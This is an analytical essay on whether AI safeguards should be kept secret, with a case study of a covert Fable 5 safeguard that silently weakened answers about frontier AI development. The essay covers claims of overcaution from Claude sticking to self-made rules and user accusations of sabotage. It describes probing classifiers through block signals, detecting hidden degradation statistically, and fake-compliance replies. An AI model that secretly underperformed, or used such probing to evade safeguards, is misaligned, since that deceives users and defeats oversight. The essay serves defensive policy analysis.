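*Security by Obscurity*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. Second, they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess, which nobody can do for a design. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them.

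No part of a classifier works like this. The threshold $\tau$ is easy to change, but the company can't move it far without letting harmful requests through or blocking many more harmless ones. The weights are harder to guess, but they aren't random. The company trains them to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so two classifiers trained on similar data will probably share some of their mistakes. An attacker also doesn't need to know the weights to get past the classifier, because finding one harmful request that it wrongly allows is enough.

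Replacing a stolen key can take seconds, and the old key is then useless for new messages. But if someone stole a classifier's weights, the company would have to train a new classifier, which takes Sangfor most of a day. Some jailbreaks the thief developed against the old classifier might still work on the new one.

The Princeton post also explains why militaries rely on secrets that cryptographers would rather not depend on. Encryption can't protect a troopship, so the navy has to hide its route. A company that runs a classifier is in a position more like the navy's than the cryptographer's.

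### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tries to show how armies could be right to keep their defences secret and cryptographers could also be right to publish theirs. He sorts cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
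| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out without it. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an earlier draft of the theory, describes a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but if that intruder survives or warns the others, everyone who comes later will walk around it. Secrecy therefore helps most when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each one, and they don't share what they learn.

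A public chatbot meets the first two conditions poorly. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search used 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and each reply showed whether the request had been blocked.

The third condition is less clear. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, which suggests that many attackers had not known about the flaws. Swire's interviews with security experts also suggested that knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow someone else's instructions step by step and get stuck if one step fails. A criminal who buys a jailbreak may get stuck this way as soon as the company changes its classifier.

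In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, objected that Swire had misunderstood how people find flaws in software. Aitel wrote that researchers run their own copy of a program and can reset it after every failure, so they never face anything like a first attack. But Aitel allowed an exception for web applications, which run on someone else's computer. A chatbot's classifier fits that exception because each query goes through the company's servers, where the company can count it, charge for it or close the account. Secrecy should therefore help an AI company more than a firm that sells packaged software, as long as attackers can't do most of their work on a substitute system.

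Swire also points out that intruders discover the pit when they fall into it, but may never learn that a hidden camera has filmed them. A classifier that blocks requests immediately is like the pit. Monitoring for patterns across accounts is more like the camera, so there is a stronger case for hiding the details of that monitoring.

The defender can still reveal a hidden camera by acting on what it records. In the First World War, British intelligence decrypted a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to know, but publishing the telegram could have shown the Germans that Britain had broken their code. So the British made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

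An AI company has the same problem when its monitoring catches someone probing its safeguards. Delaying the ban reveals less than banning them immediately, but it gives them more time to continue.

### How fast a secret runs out

Suppose that a safeguard has one hidden feature, such as a topic it handles badly, and that each attempt uncovers the feature with probability $p = 0.001$. If attackers share what they find, the probability that the feature is still secret after $n$ attempts is

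$$(1-p)^n.$$

This chance is about 90% after 100 attempts, 50% after 693, 37% after 1,000, and about 0.005% after 10,000.

Attackers are much more likely to learn of the feature if they share their findings. If 100 attackers make 100 attempts each without sharing, about ten of them will discover it, whereas all 100 will almost certainly know it if they share.

The kind of secret also matters. If the feature is more like a camera, and each attempt has only a one in ten million chance of uncovering it, there is a 94% chance that it will still be secret after 660,000 attempts.

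A defender can also change its defences often and unpredictably, as Swire suggests, so that each attack is again like a first attack. If the company replaced the feature after every 100 attempts, attackers would know the current version only about 5% of the time. But if probers made 10,000 attempts a day in total, the company would have to replace the feature about every 14 minutes. If it replaced the feature every 16 hours, the fastest that Sangfor's retraining allows, each version would have about a 0.1% chance of still being secret when it was replaced.

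These figures depend heavily on $p$, which the company has to estimate. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that it is harder to estimate what attackers learn than Swire's paper suggests, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire replied that making this estimate is often hard. In the example, a company that believed $p$ was 0.0001 would expect a 90% chance of keeping its secret through 1,000 attempts, when the true chance is 37%.

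The formula also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. In practice, people often repeat each other's ideas, which makes a secret last longer. But a near miss can help them find it sooner by showing them what to try next.

### When the attacker gets one try

Secrecy should help most against an attacker who can't query the target beforehand. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured its value in that situation, using image classifiers and pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker prepares each picture on a surrogate, which is another image classifier, and then submits it to the target once.

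The defender may have used an ordinary model or one built to resist such pictures, and the attacker can prepare on a surrogate of either kind. The researchers tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that attackers did better when their surrogate was the same kind as the target. The table shows the average share of pictures that the target misclassified on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

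| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In the secret version, both sides choose at the same time, and the likely outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The open version is a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice. The value of secrecy is the difference between the two outcomes.

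The averages in the table illustrate this. If the defender always used a defended model, the attacker would always prepare attacks on one. The defender would then do slightly better with an undefended model, because defended models make more mistakes on ordinary photographs (28.3% compared with 24.1%). But if the defender switched, the attacker would start preparing attacks on undefended models and fool the defender's model far more often.

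In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. The defender uses a defended model about 92% of the time, the attacker prepares on one about 96% of the time, and the error rate is 32.2%. If the defender must reveal its choice first, it picks a defended model and the error rate is 32.3%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The researchers solved the game separately for each attack and found somewhat larger benefits. On ImageNet, knowing the defender's choice helped the attacker with six of the nine attacks, and the average advantage was 0.33 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, it helped with five, and the average was 0.46 points.

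In a second game, the attacker also chose which of the nine attacks to use. The advantage fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet, where the attacker used one attack about 96% of the time and another the rest of the time. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was zero, because one attack was always the attacker's best choice.

Secrecy helps much more against an attacker who guesses wrong about the defence. Attackers who could prepare on a defended model did 3.73 times as much damage on CIFAR-10, and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet, as attackers who could use only undefended ones. Hiding a defence therefore helps a lot if it leads attackers to assume there isn't one. That won't work for a chatbot, since everyone knows that the large AI companies use safeguards. Hiding which safeguards they use might help more, but this study didn't measure that.

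The study also leaves out query-based attacks. In a longer version of the paper, Fenaux and colleagues (2025) explain that companies can mostly counter these attacks by limiting how many queries each user sends. But someone with a chatbot account can still send some queries, and may be able to find out what the company is hiding. The measured benefit of secrecy was small even under conditions that favoured it, so hiding this one fact seems unlikely to protect a chatbot much.

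### Publishing the odds

When one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender in these games can announce the odds of using each model without doing any worse. It has to hide only which model it has drawn. In the ImageNet example, it could say that it uses a defended model 92% of the time, and the attacker still couldn't push the error rate above 32.2%. This is close to what Kerckhoffs wanted, with the odds as the public system and the random draw as the key.

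A company could copy this by training several different classifiers and choosing among them at random. Fenaux and colleagues recommend varied defences, especially if attacks developed against one tend to fail against another. The defences in the Gandalf password game missed different attacks, so such variety seems possible.

But if the company picks a classifier at random for every request, an attacker can resend a request until a classifier allows it. Picking one at random for each account would work better, because what an attacker learned on one account might then fail on the next. This again makes each attack more like a first attack. Swire proposed something similar for packaged software, which a company could sell in thousands or millions of slightly different versions.

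The disadvantage is that two people could ask the same question and get different results, and the company would have to test every version. If the company can afford to run all its classifiers on every request, doing so would stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

### When a hidden rule hurts its owner

So far, the people responding to the rule have been attackers. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) instead studies a bank whose loan applicants change their behaviour to get approved, for example by holding several credit cards. Only some of them will repay the loan. The bank knows that applicants change their behaviour and sets its rule to allow for it.

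Suppose applicants with a true credit score of 600 or more will repay, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points without becoming a better borrower. The bank approves scores of 650 and above. If it publishes this rule, everyone with a true score between 600 and 649 raises it to 650 and gets the loan. Anyone below 600 can't reach 650, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the rule, and applicants work out from their friends' results that the threshold is 645. Applicants with true scores between 600 and 644 raise their scores to 645, and the bank turns them down. Those with scores between 645 and 649 think they already qualify and do nothing, so the bank refuses them too. The applicants' guess is only five points too low, but the bank now refuses good borrowers across a range of 50 points.

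If they had guessed 655 instead, they would have aimed too high, and only those between 600 and 604 would have lost out. So a hidden rule does more harm when people think it is more lenient than it is.

Ghalme and colleagues call the cost to the bank the *price of opacity*. If $f$ is the bank's rule and $\hat f$ is what applicants believe it to be, the price is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, \hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f, f),$$

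which is the bank's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. The price can be negative, because the applicants' mistakes may happen to cancel out some of the bank's. But the researchers proved that it is positive under certain conditions, and found in experiments with real loan data that it can be large. Applicants with few social connections suffered most, since they had fewer results to learn from.

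Biologists, students and programmers are in a similar position when they reword a blocked question. If they know what triggered the classifier, they can leave out a detail they didn't need. Otherwise, they may remove the wrong detail, get blocked again and give up, and the company loses a customer it wanted to serve.

The comparison is weaker for a classifier with a wide safety margin. Explaining the rule doesn't help a virologist if the company intends to block all virology.

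### What openness gives the defender

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it makes owners overconfident and keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. They argue that a flaw is itself the danger, whether or not anyone has published an attack on it.

Their main example is *anonymisation*, which means removing the details that identify people from a dataset. Organisations once treated it as a reason to publish private data freely. Then researchers identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released, and later work showed that none of the methods gave perfect anonymity. Organisations became more careful about what they published because researchers had been able to examine the data and discuss the flaws openly.

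Hall and colleagues also want developers to publish a *threat model*, a statement of which attacks a system should withstand and which it isn't built to stop. For instance, an AI company could say that it tested its classifiers against people typing by hand but not against large automated searches. Attackers would learn something from this, but a business customer would know when to add its own protections.

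But openness probably helps an AI company less than it helps most software makers. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves and nobody can fix the problem for all of them. Anthropic can replace Fable 5's classifiers for everyone at once, so it needs outsiders' help only to find flaws. And outsiders can find many flaws with an ordinary account, without seeing the classifiers' weights.

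Publishing the weights would help attackers much more than it would help anyone else. They could search for jailbreaks on their own computers, where the company can't count their queries or ban them.

Hall and colleagues note that developers train many AI systems to do well on a measure that stands in for what they really want, and that revealing the measure can make it easier to game. They say this has no good parallel in ordinary computer security. A classifier's score is such a measure, so their argument supports publishing the rules and test results more than publishing the score.

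### Does cheap AI labour shorten the life of a secret?

A secret also protects a system by making attackers spend time on working it out. AI agents could do that work instead.

*AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on memory chips. *Rowhammer* is a weakness that lets a program change data in one part of a chip by repeatedly reading a nearby part. Chip makers add defences against it and keep the design of those defences secret.

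Saroiu and colleagues, several of whom are from Microsoft, gave AI agents full, partial or no knowledge of seven such defences. The agents had to make stored data change, or trigger as much protective activity or delay as possible. They achieved these goals at all three levels of knowledge, and the researchers concluded that secrecy "should not be counted as a defense layer".

All seven defences were underprovisioned (too weak for the job), so the study shows that secrecy doesn't make up for a weak defence, but it is less informative about strong ones. An agent may also reach the same goal whether or not it knows a defence's design, but take much longer without that knowledge. The delay would still be useful to a company that changes its defences often.

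People can uncover these designs too. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) were the first to work out the hidden defences in DDR5, a recent type of memory chip. They found far fewer blind spots than in the previous generation, and an attack has to track thousands of the chip's refresh operations. The design was therefore harder to attack than its predecessor, even after it was known.

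In the earlier example, a secret has an even chance of surviving 693 attempts. One person making 50 attempts a day would need two weeks to make that many, while 1,000 AI agents each working at that pace would need about 20 minutes. AI also speeds up the defender, but automation made Sangfor's updates only about two to four times faster. If attackers become 1,000 times faster and updates four times faster, attackers get 250 times as many attempts at each version.

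This applies fully to anything an attacker can test in private, such as a memory chip they own or a downloaded model. A company can still limit queries to its own classifier, and cheap labour doesn't remove that limit. But better agents may learn more from each query, and can do more of the preparation on stand-ins, so attackers will probably still uncover the secret sooner. Details of the company's monitoring should stay secret longest, because an agent that never sees the monitoring respond has little to learn from.

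### Which assumptions decide?

The theories disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the people on the other side. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows this for a decision-maker who picks rules at random. Hiding the rule it has drawn helps against a pure opponent, but revealing it helps with people whose interests partly match the decision-maker's. If those people can see the rule, the decision-maker can learn until the extra mistakes it makes, compared with the best fixed rule, are a vanishing share of its decisions, whereas if they can't, in some cases the extra mistakes never become rarer.

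Changing the rule often can make this worse. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is higher if people give more weight to older rules. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is ten times as high. Frequent changes that confuse attackers would therefore also confuse honest users who still follow an older rule.

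A public chatbot has both honest users and probers, and a safeguard that acts without notice, as one of Fable 5's did at launch, is hidden from both. Suppose again that 1 in 100,000 accounts belongs to a prober. If the secret costs each honest user one cent in wasted time, honest users together lose about $1,000 for every prober. That is more than it's worth to slow down someone who wants to write spam, but far less than it would be worth to stop someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The company can reduce the loss by telling users which subjects it blocks and hiding only what honest users have no use for, such as the number of blocks that triggers a review.

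## Should users be told when a safeguard acts on them?

A company can hide some or all of six things about a safeguard: that it exists, its rules, the moment it acts, its reason for acting, which layer acted, and whether the answer the user gets is a real attempt to help. Fable 5's hacking classifier, for example, announces each block but doesn't show how close the request was to the boundary.

For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic hid most of this list for one of Fable 5's safeguards.

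### Fable 5's silent safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, its announcement described classifiers for three areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's promise that users would "be informed whenever" one of these classifiers handed their request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the system card, its long report on the model's tests and risks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the passage is on page 13 of 319.

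This safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced language models. The examples given were preparing the data and software for a model's first stage of training, running training across many machines, and designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable 5 would answer flagged requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic could weaken its answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In another passage, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic said that Claude would "still respond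 helpfully".

Anthropic worried about speeding up other AI developers who might lack comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the least likely to obey them.

Late on June 10, after a day of protest from researchers, Anthropic agreed to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice and to give developers' programs a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company revised the system card the next day.

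| What a company can hide | Silent version, June 9 | Visible version |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | In the system card, not the launch announcement | Disclosed |
| Its rules | A subject and three examples | The same |
| The moment it acts | Hidden | Shown |
| The reason | Hidden | Policy area given |
| The layer that acted | Hidden | Mostly shown |
| Whether the answer is sincere | Weakened answer presented as a normal one | Ordinary answer from a named, weaker model |

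Press reports got some of this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly sending requests to a lesser model, but the actual design was more deceptive. The safeguard is also easy to confuse with the one against distillation, which was visible from the start.

The change was only to what users are told. As The Next Web (2026) pointed out, the restriction itself stayed.

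### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic explained why it chose an invisible safeguard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

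The argument for not telling users is sound but incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack relied only on whether each request was blocked, and a visible fallback reveals this. A company that expects probing therefore adds a wide safety margin, so it also flags some harmless requests. If attackers can't tell which requests were flagged, the company can set the boundary much closer to the requests it wants to stop. Mowshowitz makes the same argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calling the visible notice an "oracle" for anyone trying to get past the classifier.

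Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for a rival developer to find wordings that avoid it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a set of research tasks, but only 60% when the safeguard weakens it. The rival learns very little from one failure, because the model fails one task in five anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the rival needs about 80 tasks that the safeguard affects and 80 similar ones that it doesn't. With a visible notice, the rival would learn the same thing from one request. Research tasks can also take hours to run and score, so comparing thousands of wordings this way would be very slow.

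If the weakened model instead solved 78% of the tasks, the rival would need about 6,500 tasks of each kind to notice the difference, but the safeguard would lower the rival's success rate by only two percentage points. The main weakness in the case for silent degradation seems to me to be that it gets easier to notice as it withholds more help.

People disagreed about how quickly a capable rival would notice the weakening. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, one reader predicted that Chinese developers would need a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat weakened answers like refusals. Another replied that someone who has never seen the full-strength model do AI research has nothing to compare the weakened one with. The second reader has a point, because my calculation assumes that the rival can find similar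 tasks that the safeguard doesn't affect. But a rival can also compare Fable 5 with other companies' models, and Anthropic had said publicly that the weakening existed.

Another question in the post is why Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for hacking and biology, where misuse could do more immediate damage, if silence works so well. Part of the reason may be that attackers can easily check some kinds of hacking help, such as an exploit, by running it. The post's own example is harder to check: Fable 5 could pretend to search software for security holes and report that it found none. An attacker couldn't distinguish this from a real search of secure software, but neither could a programmer checking their own product, who might release it believing it was safe.

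Silent weakening is also difficult to build. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase the measured signs of distress. When the company interviewed its models about the plan, Mythos 5 raised several concerns. It prefers the visible version, though it still has some objections to it.

Much of Anthropic's argument is about the time needed to make a visible safeguard precise. The company warned in June that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers. It now charges for blocked requests on frontier AI development, and it charges only in areas where it measures few false positives. So it seems to have made a visible safeguard for this subject reasonably precise within a few months. Anthropic hasn't published either version's false positive rate, but this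 evidence suggests that hiding the safeguard did more to allow an earlier launch than to make the classifier permanently better.

### What silence costs honest users

Someone who gets a bad answer from a model with a silent safeguard has to guess whether the safeguard caused it. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are bad anyway, and the safeguard weakens 0.03% of all answers enough to make them bad. The safeguard then causes about one in 170 bad answers, so most people who suspect it of causing a bad answer are wrong.

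Weakened answers make up a much larger share of what the affected organisations receive. If all the weakened answers went to 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their requests and cause about 90% of their bad answers. The real shares are probably lower, because organisations that build AI models tend to be heavy users. Still, the users Anthropic wanted to slow down are the most likely to notice something wrong, while a university researcher affected by mistake may have only a handful of strange results as evidence.

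According to the LessWrong post, its author asked many friends who do AI safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. Some of that work, such as training models to be safer, is technically close to frontier development. The researchers became reluctant to use Fable 5 at all, so the safeguard could have slowed even research that didn't trigger it.

It also made one kind of safety research harder to interpret. Anthropic assesses its models for several dangers, including that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies. A researcher who caught Fable 5 quietly doing poor work on a training system could not have told from outside whether this was possible evidence of such misalignment or the result of company policy.

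Fable 5's safeguards disrupted many independent tests, but evaluators could measure the disruption because the safeguards were visible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference moved the model from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, evaluators separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those the safeguards diverted. The pass rate was 22.8% for the tasks it did alone and 17.6% for the diverted ones.

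The second group had to search the logs to do this, because Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch there instead of in the answer. If the safeguard had been silent, they would have found no switch. Evaluators would have reported a lower score for AI research and attributed it to the model's ability. Outsiders use such scores to judge how soon AI might speed up its own development, so a hidden limit would make that seem further away than it is.

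Users also can't contest a decision they don't know about. The LessWrong post argues that Anthropic's classifiers have become more precise partly because people complained about bad refusals. The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier followed months of highly visible bad refusals. If that classifier had acted silently, Anthropic could still have found some errors by reviewing flagged requests, but it would have had less reason to fix them quickly. When a silent classifier flags too much, users may have only a vague impression that the model has got worse, and a company could even widen such a safeguard without outsiders noticing.

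Much of the anger was about honesty. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes a Reddit user who considered a refusal "fair enough" but described the silent version as taking customers' money and poisoning their code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* reports that Elie Bakouch, an AI training specialist, called it lying to the user. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, found the hacking and biology classifiers frustrating but was willing to accept them because users were told when one acted. He asked why Anthropic hadn't built the same kind of classifier for AI research, and Anthropic did so the next day.

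Some objections would have applied whether or not Anthropic told users about the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while denying it to others.

Mowshowitz defends Anthropic on one point, pointing out that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain outputs and that users mostly can't see this happening either. But such training usually applies to everyone equally, so evaluators can test what the public gets. The Fable 5 safeguard acted only on particular requests and concealed when it did.

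He still concludes that hiding the safeguard was the worse choice, because a hidden safeguard can make users nervous about many more requests than it affects. If a silent safeguard affected 0.03% of requests but made people nervous about 3% of them, he would prefer a visible one that triggered on 0.3%. Those users would know what had happened and still get an answer from Opus 4.8. One LessWrong reader's experience supports this. The visible safeguard wrongly switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, but the work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told.

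His 3% was invented for the argument. Five months later, though, something like it happened.

### Suspicion after the safeguard had gone

*Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts how a post on X on November 24, 2026, set off a wave of claims that Claude was deliberately sabotaging machine learning projects. One developer compared a model that Claude had been training for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini had trained for only 4,000. He also said that a Gemini review of his other projects had found "active decisions" to slow down his tools. A discussion of the claims on the forum Hacker News received more than 600 points.

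Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work, but he acknowledged June's silent safeguard and called it a mistake. Levytam (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that Anthropic attributed some of the recent complaints to overcaution. Arbus said that Claude could become too attached to rules it had made for itself during long tasks, and that this also happened with models that had no special limits on AI research.

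The evidence for sabotage was poor. Two training runs can differ for many reasons, and some users relied on confessions they had got from Claude. The software founder Drew Breunig, quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练*, objected that questioning a model proves nothing, because after a long, frustrating session it will almost always apologise, even if it did the right thing. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working on frontier AI.

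Anthropic had given them a further reason for doubt by limiting its newest model, Fable 5.2, in the specific research skills that would most directly speed up AI development. Arbus answered that this makes the model less capable without secretly damaging anyone's work. The distinction is reasonable, because a limit of this kind doesn't depend on a classifier deciding that a particular user is suspicious, so there is no moment when the company could notify anyone. But a developer looking at disappointing code may find it hard to tell the difference.

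It's impossible to say how much of this suspicion came from the June safeguard. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026 developers had already accused Anthropic of quietly changing its programming tool in ways that made it worse. Even so, Anthropic's denials were still harder to believe in November because it had run the safeguard silently for about two days.

### Delayed bans and hidden demotion

Online games have used hidden enforcement for much longer. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, uses software that looks for cheating programs on players' computers, and often waits days or weeks before banning the players it catches. If bans were immediate, the maker of a cheating program would know which version Valve had detected. If the maker releases a new version every day and the ban comes two weeks later, any of about 14 versions could be the one Valve detected.

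During the delay, cheaters keep spoiling other people's games, and mistakes can build up. In July 2010, Valve admitted that a fault in its system had wrongly banned about 12,000 players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* over roughly two weeks. It reversed the bans and gave each player a free copy of another game. Valve could do this because even a delayed ban eventually becomes visible, so the players knew something had happened and could complain. A delayed ban hides the moment of detection, whereas Fable 5's silent safeguard was designed so that the user would never find out.

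A social network can show someone's posts to fewer people without telling them, a practice known as *shadow banning*. It works well against spammers, who waste their effort on posts that few people see instead of opening a new account. It also affects people who aren't spammers. Twitter had denied shadow banning and sometimes blamed bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2021) checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs of restricted visibility and found that random bugs were a statistically unlikely explanation, partly because restricted accounts tended to be connected to each other.

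So outsiders can uncover a hidden restriction, but it took millions of observations, and an individual user can observe only their own account. Many users therefore guess. In *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Gabriel Nicholas surveyed American social media users and found that nearly one in ten believed a platform had secretly restricted them. Some were surely right, but the others had probably just written posts that interested few people, and they had no way to find that out.

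### False signs of success

A defender can also make an attack appear to have worked. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) tests this against automated attackers, which keep changing a request until a grading program classes the model's reply as compliant. When the defence flags a possible attack, it generates a reply that looks like harmful help but contains none, and checks that the reply would probably fool a grader. The attacking program then stops searching because its grader has counted the reply as a success.

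The method cut attackers' success rates by up to 92%, and to zero in some tests where the researchers combined it with other defences. The 92% is the best result across several models and kinds of attack, so it shouldn't be read as typical. The defence depends on the attacker using a grader that doesn't check answers carefully. The UK AI Security Institute checked the answers it received for specific technical details, so a fake reply would have scored badly. Fake replies might still waste some of such an attacker's time, but the attacker could learn to recognise them.

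The risk to honest users depends on how often the defence wrongly flags them. If a company answered every flagged exchange with a convincing false answer, even the 0.05% flag rate of Cunningham and colleagues' system would mean 500 false answers per million exchanges, and most would probably go to people with harmless questions. Someone who gets a refusal can look for the information elsewhere, but a hospital pharmacist who gets a plausible false answer about a toxic dose may act on it.

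For that reason, I think even rare fake answers are hard to justify in a general chatbot. They make more sense when the company already has strong evidence that an account is running an automated attack. Such an account might send thousands of variations of one request, so a person is unlikely to be relying on the answers.

### Has anyone compared the two?

No published study appears to compare hidden and visible versions of the same AI safeguard against real attackers while measuring the effect on honest users. Anthropic is in the best position to run such a study, since it briefly deployed both versions, but it has published no attack results for either. The argument over Fable 5 is therefore based on reasoning and the public reaction.

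The closest measurements concern smaller differences in what users are told. Man and colleagues found that a safeguard's explanations help attackers, but that training the explanations against an attacker removes almost all of this help. The attacker could see the block in every case, so the experiment measures only the effect of giving a reason, not the effect of hiding the block itself.

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional security testers attack a practice network. They varied whether the network contained decoys (fake machines meant to waste an intruder's time) and whether they warned the testers that decoys might be present. The decoys most hindered the testers who had been warned about them.

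This suggests that a company can admit that it has hidden defences, as long as it doesn't identify them, and may even benefit from doing so. Attackers who know about decoys have to doubt everything they find, but so do honest users. The people attacking the practice network had no legitimate work to do there, whereas the researchers who distrusted Fable 5 were paying customers. A warning about hidden defences therefore works best where ordinary users never encounter those defences, as with monitoring across accounts.

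### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a *hosting service*, which stores information that users provide, to give a clear and specific explanation when it restricts someone's content or account for being illegal or breaking its terms. The duty covers removal, demotion, and partial or complete suspension of the service, and the Act's preamble mentions shadow banning by name. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the rule that the user broke, whether the platform used automated tools, and how to challenge the outcome.

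In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam applied this to X, formerly Twitter. The platform had restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, after its systems wrongly connected one of his posts with child sexual exploitation. The court found that X had not given him an adequate explanation.

The Act doesn't require platforms to explain their decisions to spammers who send deceptive commercial content in high volumes. In effect, lawmakers accepted that telling some people why they were caught mainly helps them avoid being caught again. They limited the exception to a group that platforms can recognise fairly reliably by its behaviour.

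It is unclear whether any of this applies to a chatbot's safeguards. A company that stores conversations might count as a hosting service, and silently weakening the chatbot's answers might count as partly suspending the service because a user broke the terms. But an AI company could reasonably argue that the duty doesn't cover it, because the article was written mainly for content that users publish, and a weakened answer doesn't remove or demote anything they wrote.

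The rules written specifically for advanced AI cover company documents rather than individual safeguard decisions, and they allow some secrecy. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign it report their safety measures to the EU's AI Office. They also publish summaries where the public needs the information to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out anything that would make safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive business information.

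California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and reports. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the complete text for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

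SB 53 lets a company withhold details of a safeguard but requires it to show that it has done so. A similar rule for individual answers would let Anthropic keep its thresholds secret but require it to tell users that a safeguard had acted. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code contains such a rule. Anthropic had disclosed the silent safeguard in its system card, and customers and researchers, more than any legal duty, seem to have made the company change it.

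### What companies publish willingly

Companies also disclose information that no law clearly requires. For example, Anthropic has published a list of the hacking-related uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block and allow. An attacker can learn from it which subjects are off limits, but could have learned that from a few blocked requests, and the list doesn't show which of two similar requests would be blocked.

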